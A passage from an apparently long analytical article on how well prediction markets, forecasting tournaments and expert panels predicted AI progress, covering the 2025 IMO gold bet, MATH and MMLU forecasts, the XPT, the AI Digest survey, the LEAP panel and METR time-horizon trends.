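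The main market was most accurate six months before the result and got worse as the result approached. Because the answer was Yes, its 82% forecast in January had a squared error of 0.03. The error was 0.30 for its 45% forecast just before the contest and 0.36 for its 40% forecast just before the announcement, both worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The "no change" baseline, a forecast of 0%, had an error of 1.

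At least one expert made a better forecast than the late market price. Greg Burnham, who writes about AI and mathematics for Epoch AI, gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold shortly before the contest, according to the discussion thread *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025). Nearly all of that 70% rested on the exam having at most one hard combinatorics problem and the system laboriously solving the rest. The exam largely fit that description, but language models won the gold, which he had not expected so soon.

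Forecasts of when AI would win gold moved much earlier between 2021 and 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces a list of median predicted dates from an unnamed poll. The median was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in 2024. All four were too late, though the last was off by only a year. Mowshowitz also quotes a mathematician who thought the result had come "right on time" according to a chart of how long a task AI agents can complete. That would support trend extrapolation, but the mathematician made the comparison after the result.

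### What OpenAI claimed and what the olympiad graded

OpenAI announced on July 19, 2025, that an experimental language model had scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. The model solved the first five problems and offered no solution to the sixth. OpenAI said it worked in two sessions of 4.5 hours, without tools or the internet. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof for the company and had to agree on the score.

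Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score on the same five problems for an advanced version of Deep Think. The olympiad's own coordinators had graded its proofs, and the IMO's president confirmed the 35 points. This is stronger evidence than the earlier announcement, though the grading confirms the proofs more than the conditions under which the model wrote them. Google said that it had kept to the time limit and had given the model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints on olympiad questions.

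Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method had not been disclosed beforehand. He pointed out that a student team that might miss bronze under normal rules could reach gold if its leader rewrote the questions, let the students work together, submitted only their best answers, or quietly withdrew the team if it failed. Mowshowitz accepts these objections but thinks they matter mainly for comparing one AI system with another, since most students would still score close to zero even with nearly all of that help.

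### How the markets settled

The main market would resolve Yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so traders were betting partly on what two people would say. One trader imagined a company announcing in December 2025 that its model could solve the July problems and that it had filtered them out of the training data. Nobody outside the company could check the claim, and only one of the two men would have to be convinced. The trader thought this possibility alone ruled out being more than 80% confident.

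Traders also argued over which contests counted. In January 2025, one trader proposed testing o3-mini, a new OpenAI model, on the 2024 problems and settling the market immediately if the model reached gold. Another, who had just bet 10,000 mana on No, objected that the model had not existed before that contest. Christiano responded that he would now judge by the 2025 olympiad alone.

Before the 2025 contest, he posted detailed terms that required the software, computers and settings to be ready before the problems were released. A company could try many systems and report the best result only if all of them together fit within the time and computing limits. If a company would not disclose the running time and its design seemed to benefit from a lot of computation, he would assume that it had taken too long. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He also said he would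 have put the chance at 10% instead of 8% if companies had until December to attempt the July problems, a point of wording that traders disputed.

None of this caused much trouble. Two companies announced results within a week of the contest and said they had met the time limit. After OpenAI's claim, one commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought the result did not yet meet the bet's standards, while another thought it met Yudkowsky's wording. The market then resolved Yes, with Christiano confirming.

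The requirement that a model be available before the contest mattered. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved No on July 29, after the evaluation project MathArena found no public model close to gold in its tests. A trader objected, citing a new paper that claimed Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, could reach gold level with a special prompting procedure. The market's creator replied that the model had been given hints. He promised to pay Yes bettors double their lost winnings if the identical procedure also reached gold, or nearly did, on the 2026 problems. Traders had the same argument on Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, where Yes stood at 6% after the contest.

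| Market | Main condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, main market | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges a gold | Yes |
| Manifold, 2025 contest only | Gold within the time limits, reported by August 20 | Final settlement unconfirmed; Google's result appears to qualify |
| Manifold, publicly accessible model | Some outsiders could use it before the contest | No |
| Manifold, published model | Released or described in detail before the contest | Final settlement unconfirmed; 6% after the contest |
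| Polymarket, 2025 | IMO Grand Challenge or AIMO Prize shows a winner | No, judging by the last trades |

A 16-trader market, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad*, also resolved its mathematics option Yes.

### Why real-money traders were at 30%

In spring 2025, a trader on the second Manifold market noticed that the chance was about 30% on "money markets" and 70% on Manifold. Another trader replied that the money markets were probably about an open-source AI winning gold, in which case the gap wouldn't mean that either forecast was badly wrong.

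Polymarket's rules support that reply. According to Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, the contract drew 929 traders and $1 million in volume. Under the first sentence of its rules, it pays if "any AI gets a gold medal". But the outcome is decided by two sources, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize (a competition for openly shared models), and one of them must show that an AI has won. As with Kalshi's olympiad contract, a closed model from OpenAI or Google could therefore reach gold without Yes paying. On Polymarket, Yes last traded at a tenth of a cent.

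The 30% and the 70% were both reasonable forecasts for their respective questions. Each has a squared error of 0.09, because the first question resolved No and the second Yes. Some Yes buyers on Polymarket had probably read only the first sentence, though, and it is impossible to tell from the price how many did. Anyone who quoted the 30% as the chance of AI reaching gold that summer was mistaken, because it was a forecast for a different question.

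Polymarket listed the contract again for 2026, with the same two sources and a deadline of December 31, 2026. Yes cost 78 cents in April, according to Orrery's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, and trades in May were mostly between 60 and 72 cents. In June it was at 82 cents, but Struct's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026* lists only 99 traders and $6,000 in volume, and one of the latest trades was worth $3. The high price is odd because two gold-level scores had apparently not been enough for the 2025 contract. Traders may have expected an open model to win, or a looser reading of the rules. The 82-cent price can't be scored as a forecast of ability without a confirmed record, from the companies or official graders, of how AI systems did at the July 2026 olympiad.

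### How much one gold medal proves

Yudkowsky won the bet, but he had also thought gold unlikely. Suppose an observer starts out trusting the two men equally, at odds of 1 to 1. The result multiplies those odds by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it:

new odds = old odds × (0.16 / 0.08) = 2 to 1

The observer should now put about 67% on Yudkowsky being the better forecaster of such questions, up from 50%. Christiano described this as one bit of credit, meaning one doubling of the odds. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 to 0.84 in Christiano's favour, which would have given him about an eighth of a bit and moved the observer only to 52%. The observer would need five independent wins like Yudkowsky's to get past 95%.

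Even a factor of two may be too large. One commenter on Christiano's post would have shifted the odds by only about 5%, because neither man had studied the question for long. Christiano largely agreed, and moved his suggestion about doubling Yudkowsky's weight into a footnote. He expected to learn more about AI than about Yudkowsky, and wrote that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

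A single event can be much stronger evidence against an extreme forecast than against a moderate one. The superforecasters gave the outcome a probability of 2.3%. Yudkowsky's 16% was seven times as high, and Manifold's early 40% was 17 times as high. But a single trader had set that 40% in a new market, so it is not good evidence that the crowd had foresight.

Christiano did better on his other prediction. He had mainly doubted that AI could solve the hardest problems, especially in combinatorics, and in 2025 no AI solved the sixth problem, a very hard one in combinatorics. His 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem was a good forecast, but Yudkowsky gave no probability to compare it with.

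The selection of problems also helped the models. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rates the hardest olympiad problems at 50. Five of the six problems in 2025 were rated 25 or below, which had happened only once before since 2000. In May, Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. Epoch AI concludes that the medal showed greater reliability, since the models had one submission per problem and left no logical gaps, but no clear new ability. An olympiad usually has two hard problems. If the third problem had also been too hard for the models, they would have scored about 28, one point short of gold in 2024.

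## The MATH and MMLU tournaments of 2021 to 2025

Between 2021 and 2025, several groups asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on a given test by a given date, with a range around it, rather than a yes-or-no outcome such as an olympiad gold medal. These were all forecasting polls, some with cash prizes for accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence about market prices. Leading models have since scored above 90% on both of the main tests, MATH and MMLU, so the polls are now mainly of historical interest, but they provided much of the early evidence that forecasters underestimate AI.

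### Two tests that looked hard in 2021

The MATH benchmark contains problems from contests for strong American high-school students. They are not multiple choice, so the system has to produce the answer itself. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published the benchmark in early 2021, when the best model got 6.9% right. Ajeya Cotra (2023), in *Language models surprised us*, reports that computer science students who had an hour to do 20 problems by hand scored between 40% and 90%. Barnett, who looked through the problems himself, commented on her article that many were routine.

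MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school level to professional exams in fields such as law and medicine. Guessing scores 25%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020, and experts answering in their own fields would score about 90%.

### Forecasts from August 2021

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley whose research group had built MATH, commissioned forecasts on both tests in August 2021. He used Hypermind, a platform where professional forecasters earn money for accurate probabilities, and asked them to predict the best score on each test as of June 30 in each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool and 60 to 70 participants, for an average of about $20 per person for each year's question.

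The forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise to 12.7% by June 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much, and wrote that he wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would have included 50%.

The best published score at the first deadline was 50.3%, from Minerva, a Google language model further trained on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Minerva wrote out its reasoning, produced many solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer. Google published the result on June 29, 2022, according to Cotra, or June 30, according to Steinhardt. Until then, the best published score was about 7%. If the paper had come out a week later, the question would have resolved at about 7% and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic, even though Google's model would have been just as good.

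The forecasters expected 57.1% on MMLU, but DeepMind's Chinchilla model had reached 67.5% three months before the deadline, so timing does not explain that miss. On both MATH and MMLU, the result fell outside the forecasters' 90% range, where only one result in ten should fall. They did better on two vision benchmarks in the same contest. The best score on recognising actions in video was 75.3%, against a forecast of 73.0%. The best score on images altered to fool the system was 66.6%, against a forecast of 70.4%. This was the only one of the four benchmarks where progress was slower than expected.

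Hypermind's software contributed to the errors by limiting how wide a range people could enter on some questions. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, thought there was about a 40% chance that a looser limit would have brought the MMLU result inside his range. He did not think it would have done the same for MATH. In *Personal forecasting retrospective* he notes that he finished slightly above average in the contest, despite missing badly on two questions that the crowd also missed badly. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and an interest in AI, for a forecast of the MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety's software had no such limit, yet the 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

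### Why Steinhardt called 72.5% too low

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June, and Metaculus opened questions with the same rules as Hypermind's. A score counted if it appeared in a paper or an official laboratory announcement, even if outsiders could not use the model. Steinhardt would settle unclear cases on MATH, which he admitted was "a bit sketchy" because he was also forecasting. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* excluded models trained on the benchmark's own data and used a public leaderboard to settle doubtful cases.

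Hypermind's median for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5%. In Steinhardt's *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022), he said this seemed too low, and he showed why with a short calculation. Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but it scored only 54.9% on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57. Minerva scored 75.0% on those. A model that matched the better of the two in each area would score

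67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2

Steinhardt gave a 65% chance that someone would combine the two models' strengths within the year. That is more than half, so his median had to be at least 74.2% even if nothing else improved. By October, another Google model, Flan-PaLM, had reached 75.2%. GPT-4 then scored 86.4% in March 2023, far above Hypermind's range. Most of that gain probably came from OpenAI building a larger model, not from the combination Steinhardt described, but his objection to the 72.5% didn't depend on which improvement came first.

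The table shows how the forecasts for each year turned out. "Middle 50%" means the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles, so half of all results should fall outside it.

| Test and deadline | Forecast | Median | Range | Score reached | Inside the range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 12.7% | Almost nothing above 20% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU, June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 57.1% | 90% range, ending below 67.5% | 67.5% | No |
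| MATH, June 2023 | Hypermind, 2022 | 64.1% | Narrow, but reaching 69.6% | 69.6% | Yes |
| | Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73% | 55–90% (middle 80%) | 69.6% | Yes |
| | Metaculus, July 2022 | 74% | Top quarter above 83% | 69.6% | Yes |
| | Metaculus, at closing | 76.3% | 70.7–79.5% (middle 50%) | 69.6% | No, just below |
| MMLU, June 2023 | Hypermind, 2022 | 72.5% | Ending well below 86.4% | 86.4% | No |
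| | Steinhardt, July 2022 | 82% | 74–89% (18th to 75th percentile) | 86.4% | Yes |
| | Metaculus, at closing | 86.6% | 85.6–87.9% (middle 50%) | 86.4% | Yes |
| MATH, June 2024 | Hypermind, 2021 | 31% | | At least 69.6% | Median far too low |
| MATH, June 2025 | Hypermind, 2021 | 52% | About 40–60% | At least 94.8% | No |
| | Metaculus, July 2022 | 88% | | At least 94.8% | Median too low |

The scores for 2024 and 2025 are minimums because the official results are missing. As of October 2025, Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) had not been resolved for 2025. However, Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked for the best score by January 1, 2025, which was 94.8%. The best score can't go down, so the 2025 result is at least that high. On MMLU, Metaculus forecasters in July 2022 expected 88% in 2024 and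 93% in 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which introduced a harder test because the old ones had become too easy, reports that the leading models scored above 90% by January 2025, so the 93% forecast was probably close.

The closing forecasts deserve less credit than the July 2022 ones. When Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* closed at 86.6%, GPT-4's score of 86.4% had been public for three months. Barnett's question closed with a median of 95%, but OpenAI had announced a MATH score of about 95% the previous September.

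On Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the extra year of news made the forecast worse. The median for June 2023 rose from 74% to 76.3%, further from the result of 69.6%. The OpenAI paper that reported this result also described a method that scored about 10 points higher, but the rules excluded it because of the data OpenAI had used to train it. In August, another paper reported 84.3% from a version of GPT-4 that could run code. One of the benchmark's creators objected that this shouldn't count, since human contestants may not use calculators, but someone else replied that the Metaculus question had no such rule. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the progress well and still missed the official number.

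### A trend line with a guess in it

On the two results for 2023, Steinhardt ranked Metaculus slightly ahead of himself and Hypermind last. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, relies on this comparison when it calls Metaculus and Steinhardt the best calibrated. Two questions from one year are too few to establish calibration, though they are enough to show that Hypermind's MMLU forecast was bad, because the result fell so far outside its range.

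Steinhardt also extrapolated trends in his working notes. MATH scores had risen by about 2.9 points a month, which gave 85% for June 2023. But scores on new benchmarks usually rise quickly and then slow down, so he assumed they would rise at 60% of the old pace and got 71%. For MMLU, he started from the 74.2% he had calculated, assumed 75% of the old pace, and got 85%.

Steinhardt's two slowed trend lines came closest, each missing by 1.4 points, but they relied on his guess about how much progress would slow. Metaculus's July 2022 medians missed by about 4 points on each test, and Hypermind's by 5.5 and 13.9. Steinhardt's unadjusted straight line for MATH missed by more than 15 points, which was worse than any of the crowd forecasts. In 2021, MATH was only a few months old, so nobody could have drawn a useful trend line for it.

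### The Metaculus AI tournament

In 2019, the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts from Metaculus on 111 questions about AI progress, due to resolve between six months and more than six years later. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had a clear answer by June 2023.

To check for bias, he looked at where each true value fell within the crowd's distribution. If the forecasts are unbiased, the true values should spread evenly across the percentiles. If most fall above the 50th, progress was faster than expected. He found no bias across the questions as a whole, but this was because errors in different directions cancelled out.

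| Type of question | Example | What forecasters did |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a language or image test | Underestimated progress |
| Computing | Chip performance per dollar | Overestimated progress |
| Research output | Number of new papers in a subfield | Overestimated progress |
| Economics | Market value of technology companies | Slightly overestimated it, within the range of chance |

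AI systems may have improved quickly on tests while their effects elsewhere lagged behind. Prieto doubts some of the evidence for this, because one computing question covered a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on when conference deadlines fall. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. An earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus, from July 2021, found weak signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

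Overall accuracy was poor. Prieto used a logarithmic score, which is higher when forecasters put more probability near the true value and zero when they spread it evenly over all possible answers. The Metaculus crowd averaged 0.70 when the questions closed, compared with 2.17 for numerical questions across the site. About 30% of its forecasts did no better than an even spread. The questions may have been harder than usual, or forecasters may have worked on them less carefully. A lack of reward is not an obvious explanation, because the tournament offered prize money.

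Questions had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and the number made no visible difference to accuracy, perhaps because 25 people already bring most of the benefit of a crowd. Forecasts scored as well on questions that settled about two years after closing as on those that settled within a year. When the crowd was too optimistic, the true value was more likely to be below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. The biggest errors were not near misses caused by a paper on the last day, as the MATH result had been.

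Forecasters did better in a smaller Metaculus tournament in late 2019 and early 2020. They were a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts, and they averaged 1.77 on 11 numerical questions, with no sign of bias. The choice of forecasters may matter more than their number, but the questions were also different, and there were only 11 of them.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

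The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. In it, 169 experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants went through four stages of discussion and had incentives both to be accurate and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

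By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to four AI outcomes, including a result on QuALITY (a test of questions about long passages of text) and the olympiad gold of July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
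| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Events with a 25% chance happen fairly often, so the experts' forecasts for the three benchmarks were not terrible individually. The superforecasters were much further off. Both groups underestimated all four results, which is more worrying than any single miss, though the results are not independent because the same few years of improvement in language models produced them all.

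In 2023, Steinhardt had already ranked the XPT experts above its superforecasters. The tournament asked about 2024 and 2030, and those results weren't yet known, so he compared both groups' forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus. In the first stage, the superforecasters had given only a 5% chance of scores on MATH passing 55% by 2024. Steinhardt thought they had not accounted for Minerva, which had just scored 50.3%. They later raised their forecasts, and one participant cited the 2022 surprise as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

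Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in the XPT failed to beat either of two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extrapolated the trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that move slowly. On questions about unlikely events, a sensible forecaster can lose every time. If the true chance of a disaster is 2%, someone who answers 2% scores slightly worse than someone who answers 0% whenever the disaster doesn't happen, and in a short contest it usually doesn't. On slow-moving quantities, forecasters did badly because they expected too much change. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the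 air, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

The median forecast of all participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but none that it beat trend extrapolation. A median removes errors that differ from person to person, because guesses that are too high offset guesses that are too low. It can't remove an error that most people share, and both groups' forecasts were too low on AI and too high on climate technology.

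Discussion between the experts and superforecasters may have made some of their errors more similar. The experts initially forecast a much higher cost for the most expensive AI training run than the superforecasters did, but lowered their forecasts after the discussion, according to a reader of Cotra's article who had checked the tournament's full report. Their final forecasts for 2030 were around $100–180 million, whereas Cotra expected the cost to pass $1 billion by 2025.

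The comparison with the algorithms covers AI together with bioweapons, nuclear weapons and energy, so it doesn't show that a trend line would have beaten the XPT forecasters on AI alone. On the AI benchmarks, the no-change algorithm would have done very badly.

### Why the early forecasts were too low

The gap between experts and superforecasters suggests that too few participants knew the field. A critic of the XPT argued that most participants, including the experts, knew little about AI. But knowing the field didn't help Steinhardt in 2021, when he expected slower progress on his own group's benchmark than the Hypermind forecasters did. He believed most machine-learning researchers would have been even further off, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

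Steinhardt did much better in 2022, after spending an hour with his research group listing possible improvements and estimating how much each might add. He named most of the right ones, though he forgot that larger models usually also train on more data. Experts seem to have an advantage when they work through a forecast this way. Steinhardt's poor impression of his colleagues' forecasts came from casual hallway conversations, where nobody had to write down a number.

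Hypermind's record fits well with anchoring, which means staying too close to a figure one has just seen. Its forecasters predicted 12.7% on MATH in 2021, when the current score was 6.9%, and 72.5% on MMLU in 2022, when the current score was 67.5%. One participant recalled that the site displayed current scores beside the questions and suspected that this lowered the forecasts of less informed participants. The Metaculus forecasters knew the same scores and still expected about 82% on MMLU. They could also read on their question page that the 2022 result had been far outside Hypermind's range, which may have encouraged them to forecast higher scores.

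Some of the surprise was probably unavoidable. A single paper raised the best published MATH score by 43 points, a jump that no earlier trend suggested. The benchmark's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and wrote that major progress would need new methods. This largely excuses the median forecast of 12.7%, but is a weaker excuse for putting almost no probability on scores above 20%. A reader of Steinhardt's results pointed out that researchers had tried very few models on MATH by then, and that scores on LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, had risen from 7% to 49% within a year. Forecasters who had checked how much scores on other new benchmarks rose in their first year would have had reason to allow for a jump.

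The jump explains much less of the forecasting error on MMLU, where scores had been rising steadily and the Hypermind forecasters were still too low two years in a row. Crowds did not always underestimate progress, however. Metaculus ended up too high on MATH in 2023, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that later survey medians were close to the results on most benchmarks.

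## Expert panels and trend lines on 2025 and 2026 scores

Forecasts of AI scores for 2025 were much better than the early ones on MATH and MMLU. The main evidence is a poll by the website AI Digest, in which 421 participants predicted five benchmark scores about a year ahead and came close on most. A more distinguished group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, then made forecasts for 2026 that new models soon beat or nearly reached. The difference in accuracy seems to depend less on expertise than on how much each group trusted the recent trend.

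### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest found most of its participants through its newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly, for example in human extinction. On most of the benchmarks, the group did not overestimate progress, even though so many of its members expected AI to advance quickly.

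| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | Professional security-contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
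| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

Some benchmarks have two starting scores because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. RE-Bench comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. On its scale, 0 is the score of the code a model starts with, and 1 is the score of human experts.

The median forecast missed by 20 points on Cybench and 13 on OSWorld, where a forecast of no change would have missed by 47 and 48. On SWE-bench Verified, the median forecast was only slightly better than repeating o3's score, missing by 7 points instead of 9. Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained the result, which is almost perfect calibration, although fewer than two in five participants gave a range.

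The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky, because two groups of forecasters made errors in opposite directions that partly cancelled. The median forecast was around 30% below the final score among people who answered before o3, and around 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. The later group had just seen the record jump from 2% to 24%, but the 24% was OpenAI's own figure. Epoch AI, whose tests decided the outcome, got only about 18.7% from the same model.

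Two of the other results are less reliable than they appear. The RE-Bench score is Gemini 3 Pro's on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models that nobody had tested might have beaten it. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the crowd's forecast was for a somewhat different test.

Cybench was the only benchmark on which the forecasts were far off. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that participants had written and found that many had only remarked that the tasks looked hard, without extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because doing so would bring scrutiny.

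### Revenue and risk ratings

The same people did much worse outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% confidence ranges included that figure.

Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many participants also went wrong by following a trend, which people had failed to do on Cybench. They assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

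Forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of the danger from its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three related questions about one company are very little evidence. In contrast, the forecasters overestimated public concern about AI. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

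Participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates AI research. Its staff finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they did best on Cybench and public concern, and worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where their forecasts were too high.

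### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, started the LEAP panel in June 2025. LEAP polls more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public for forecasts each month. The experts are computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry, and about a quarter of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

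In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute says the 2026 question will resolve at 33% or higher, so the median forecast for that year was at least 19 points too low. GPT-5.2 also reached the median forecast for 2030 about five years early.

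The jump is less dramatic as a count of problems. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the hard set has only 15. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, which was cautious but not absurd. Luck also matters a lot on such a short test. A model with a one-in-three chance on every problem would solve five on average, but its score would typically vary by nearly two problems in either direction.

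### How METR measures a time horizon

LEAP also forecasts METR's time horizon, which measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To measure their length, METR pays skilled programmers to do them and averages the times of the successful attempts. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve for how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which that chance is 80%.

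GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong. These horizons measure how long the tasks take humans, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long and always failed on another third, so it did not have an even chance on each two-hour task.

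The measure suits trend extrapolation because, unlike a percentage score, it has no upper limit in principle. METR compared several curves for models released from 2019 to March 2025 and found that steady doubling fitted far better than a straight line or a hyperbola. If the horizon is *H* today and doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it will be

*H* × 2^(*m*/*d*)

METR's original estimate of *d* was seven months. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set, raising the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The new estimates showed faster recent progress. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of that update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

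A small change in *d* makes a large difference within a year. In mid-January 2026, before the update, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would report by December. The record was just under five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours by December. She suspected that progress had sped up, so she forecast 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, on Planned Obsolescence, that her forecast already looked much too low. She guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Around the same time, play-money traders in Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* market forecast about 20 hours.

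### The panel's forecast of 3.4 hours

LEAP's eighth wave opened on April 20, 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The end of the year was 8.4 months away, so the two trends gave:

- doubling every seven months: 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) = 3.4 hours
- doubling every four months: 1.5 × 2^(8.4/4) = 6.4 hours

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The experts seem to have extended METR's old trend, although evidence for the faster one had been public since January.

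Their answer to another question in the same wave doesn't fit that explanation. When asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. If the horizon doubled every seven months from 1.5 hours, it would reach eight hours in September 2027, and if it doubled every four months, in February 2027. Reaching eight hours in 2030 would require a doubling time of about a year and a half or more. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or most of them were not using a doubling time and the match with seven months is a coincidence. Many of them may have reached 3.4 hours by assuming that the figure would a bit more than double.

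The result of the calculation also depends on its starting point. The survey was dated April 20, but whichever model held the record had come out earlier, and companies had been working on its successors since. The table shows the results if the 1.5-hour figure is dated to the beginning of February instead, or if the forecaster starts from the record METR published on May 8.

| Starting point | Year-end horizon, doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
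|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours on April 20 | 3.4 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 1.5 hours on February 1 | 4.4 hours | 10 hours |
| 3.1 hours on May 8 | 6.7 hours | 12 hours |

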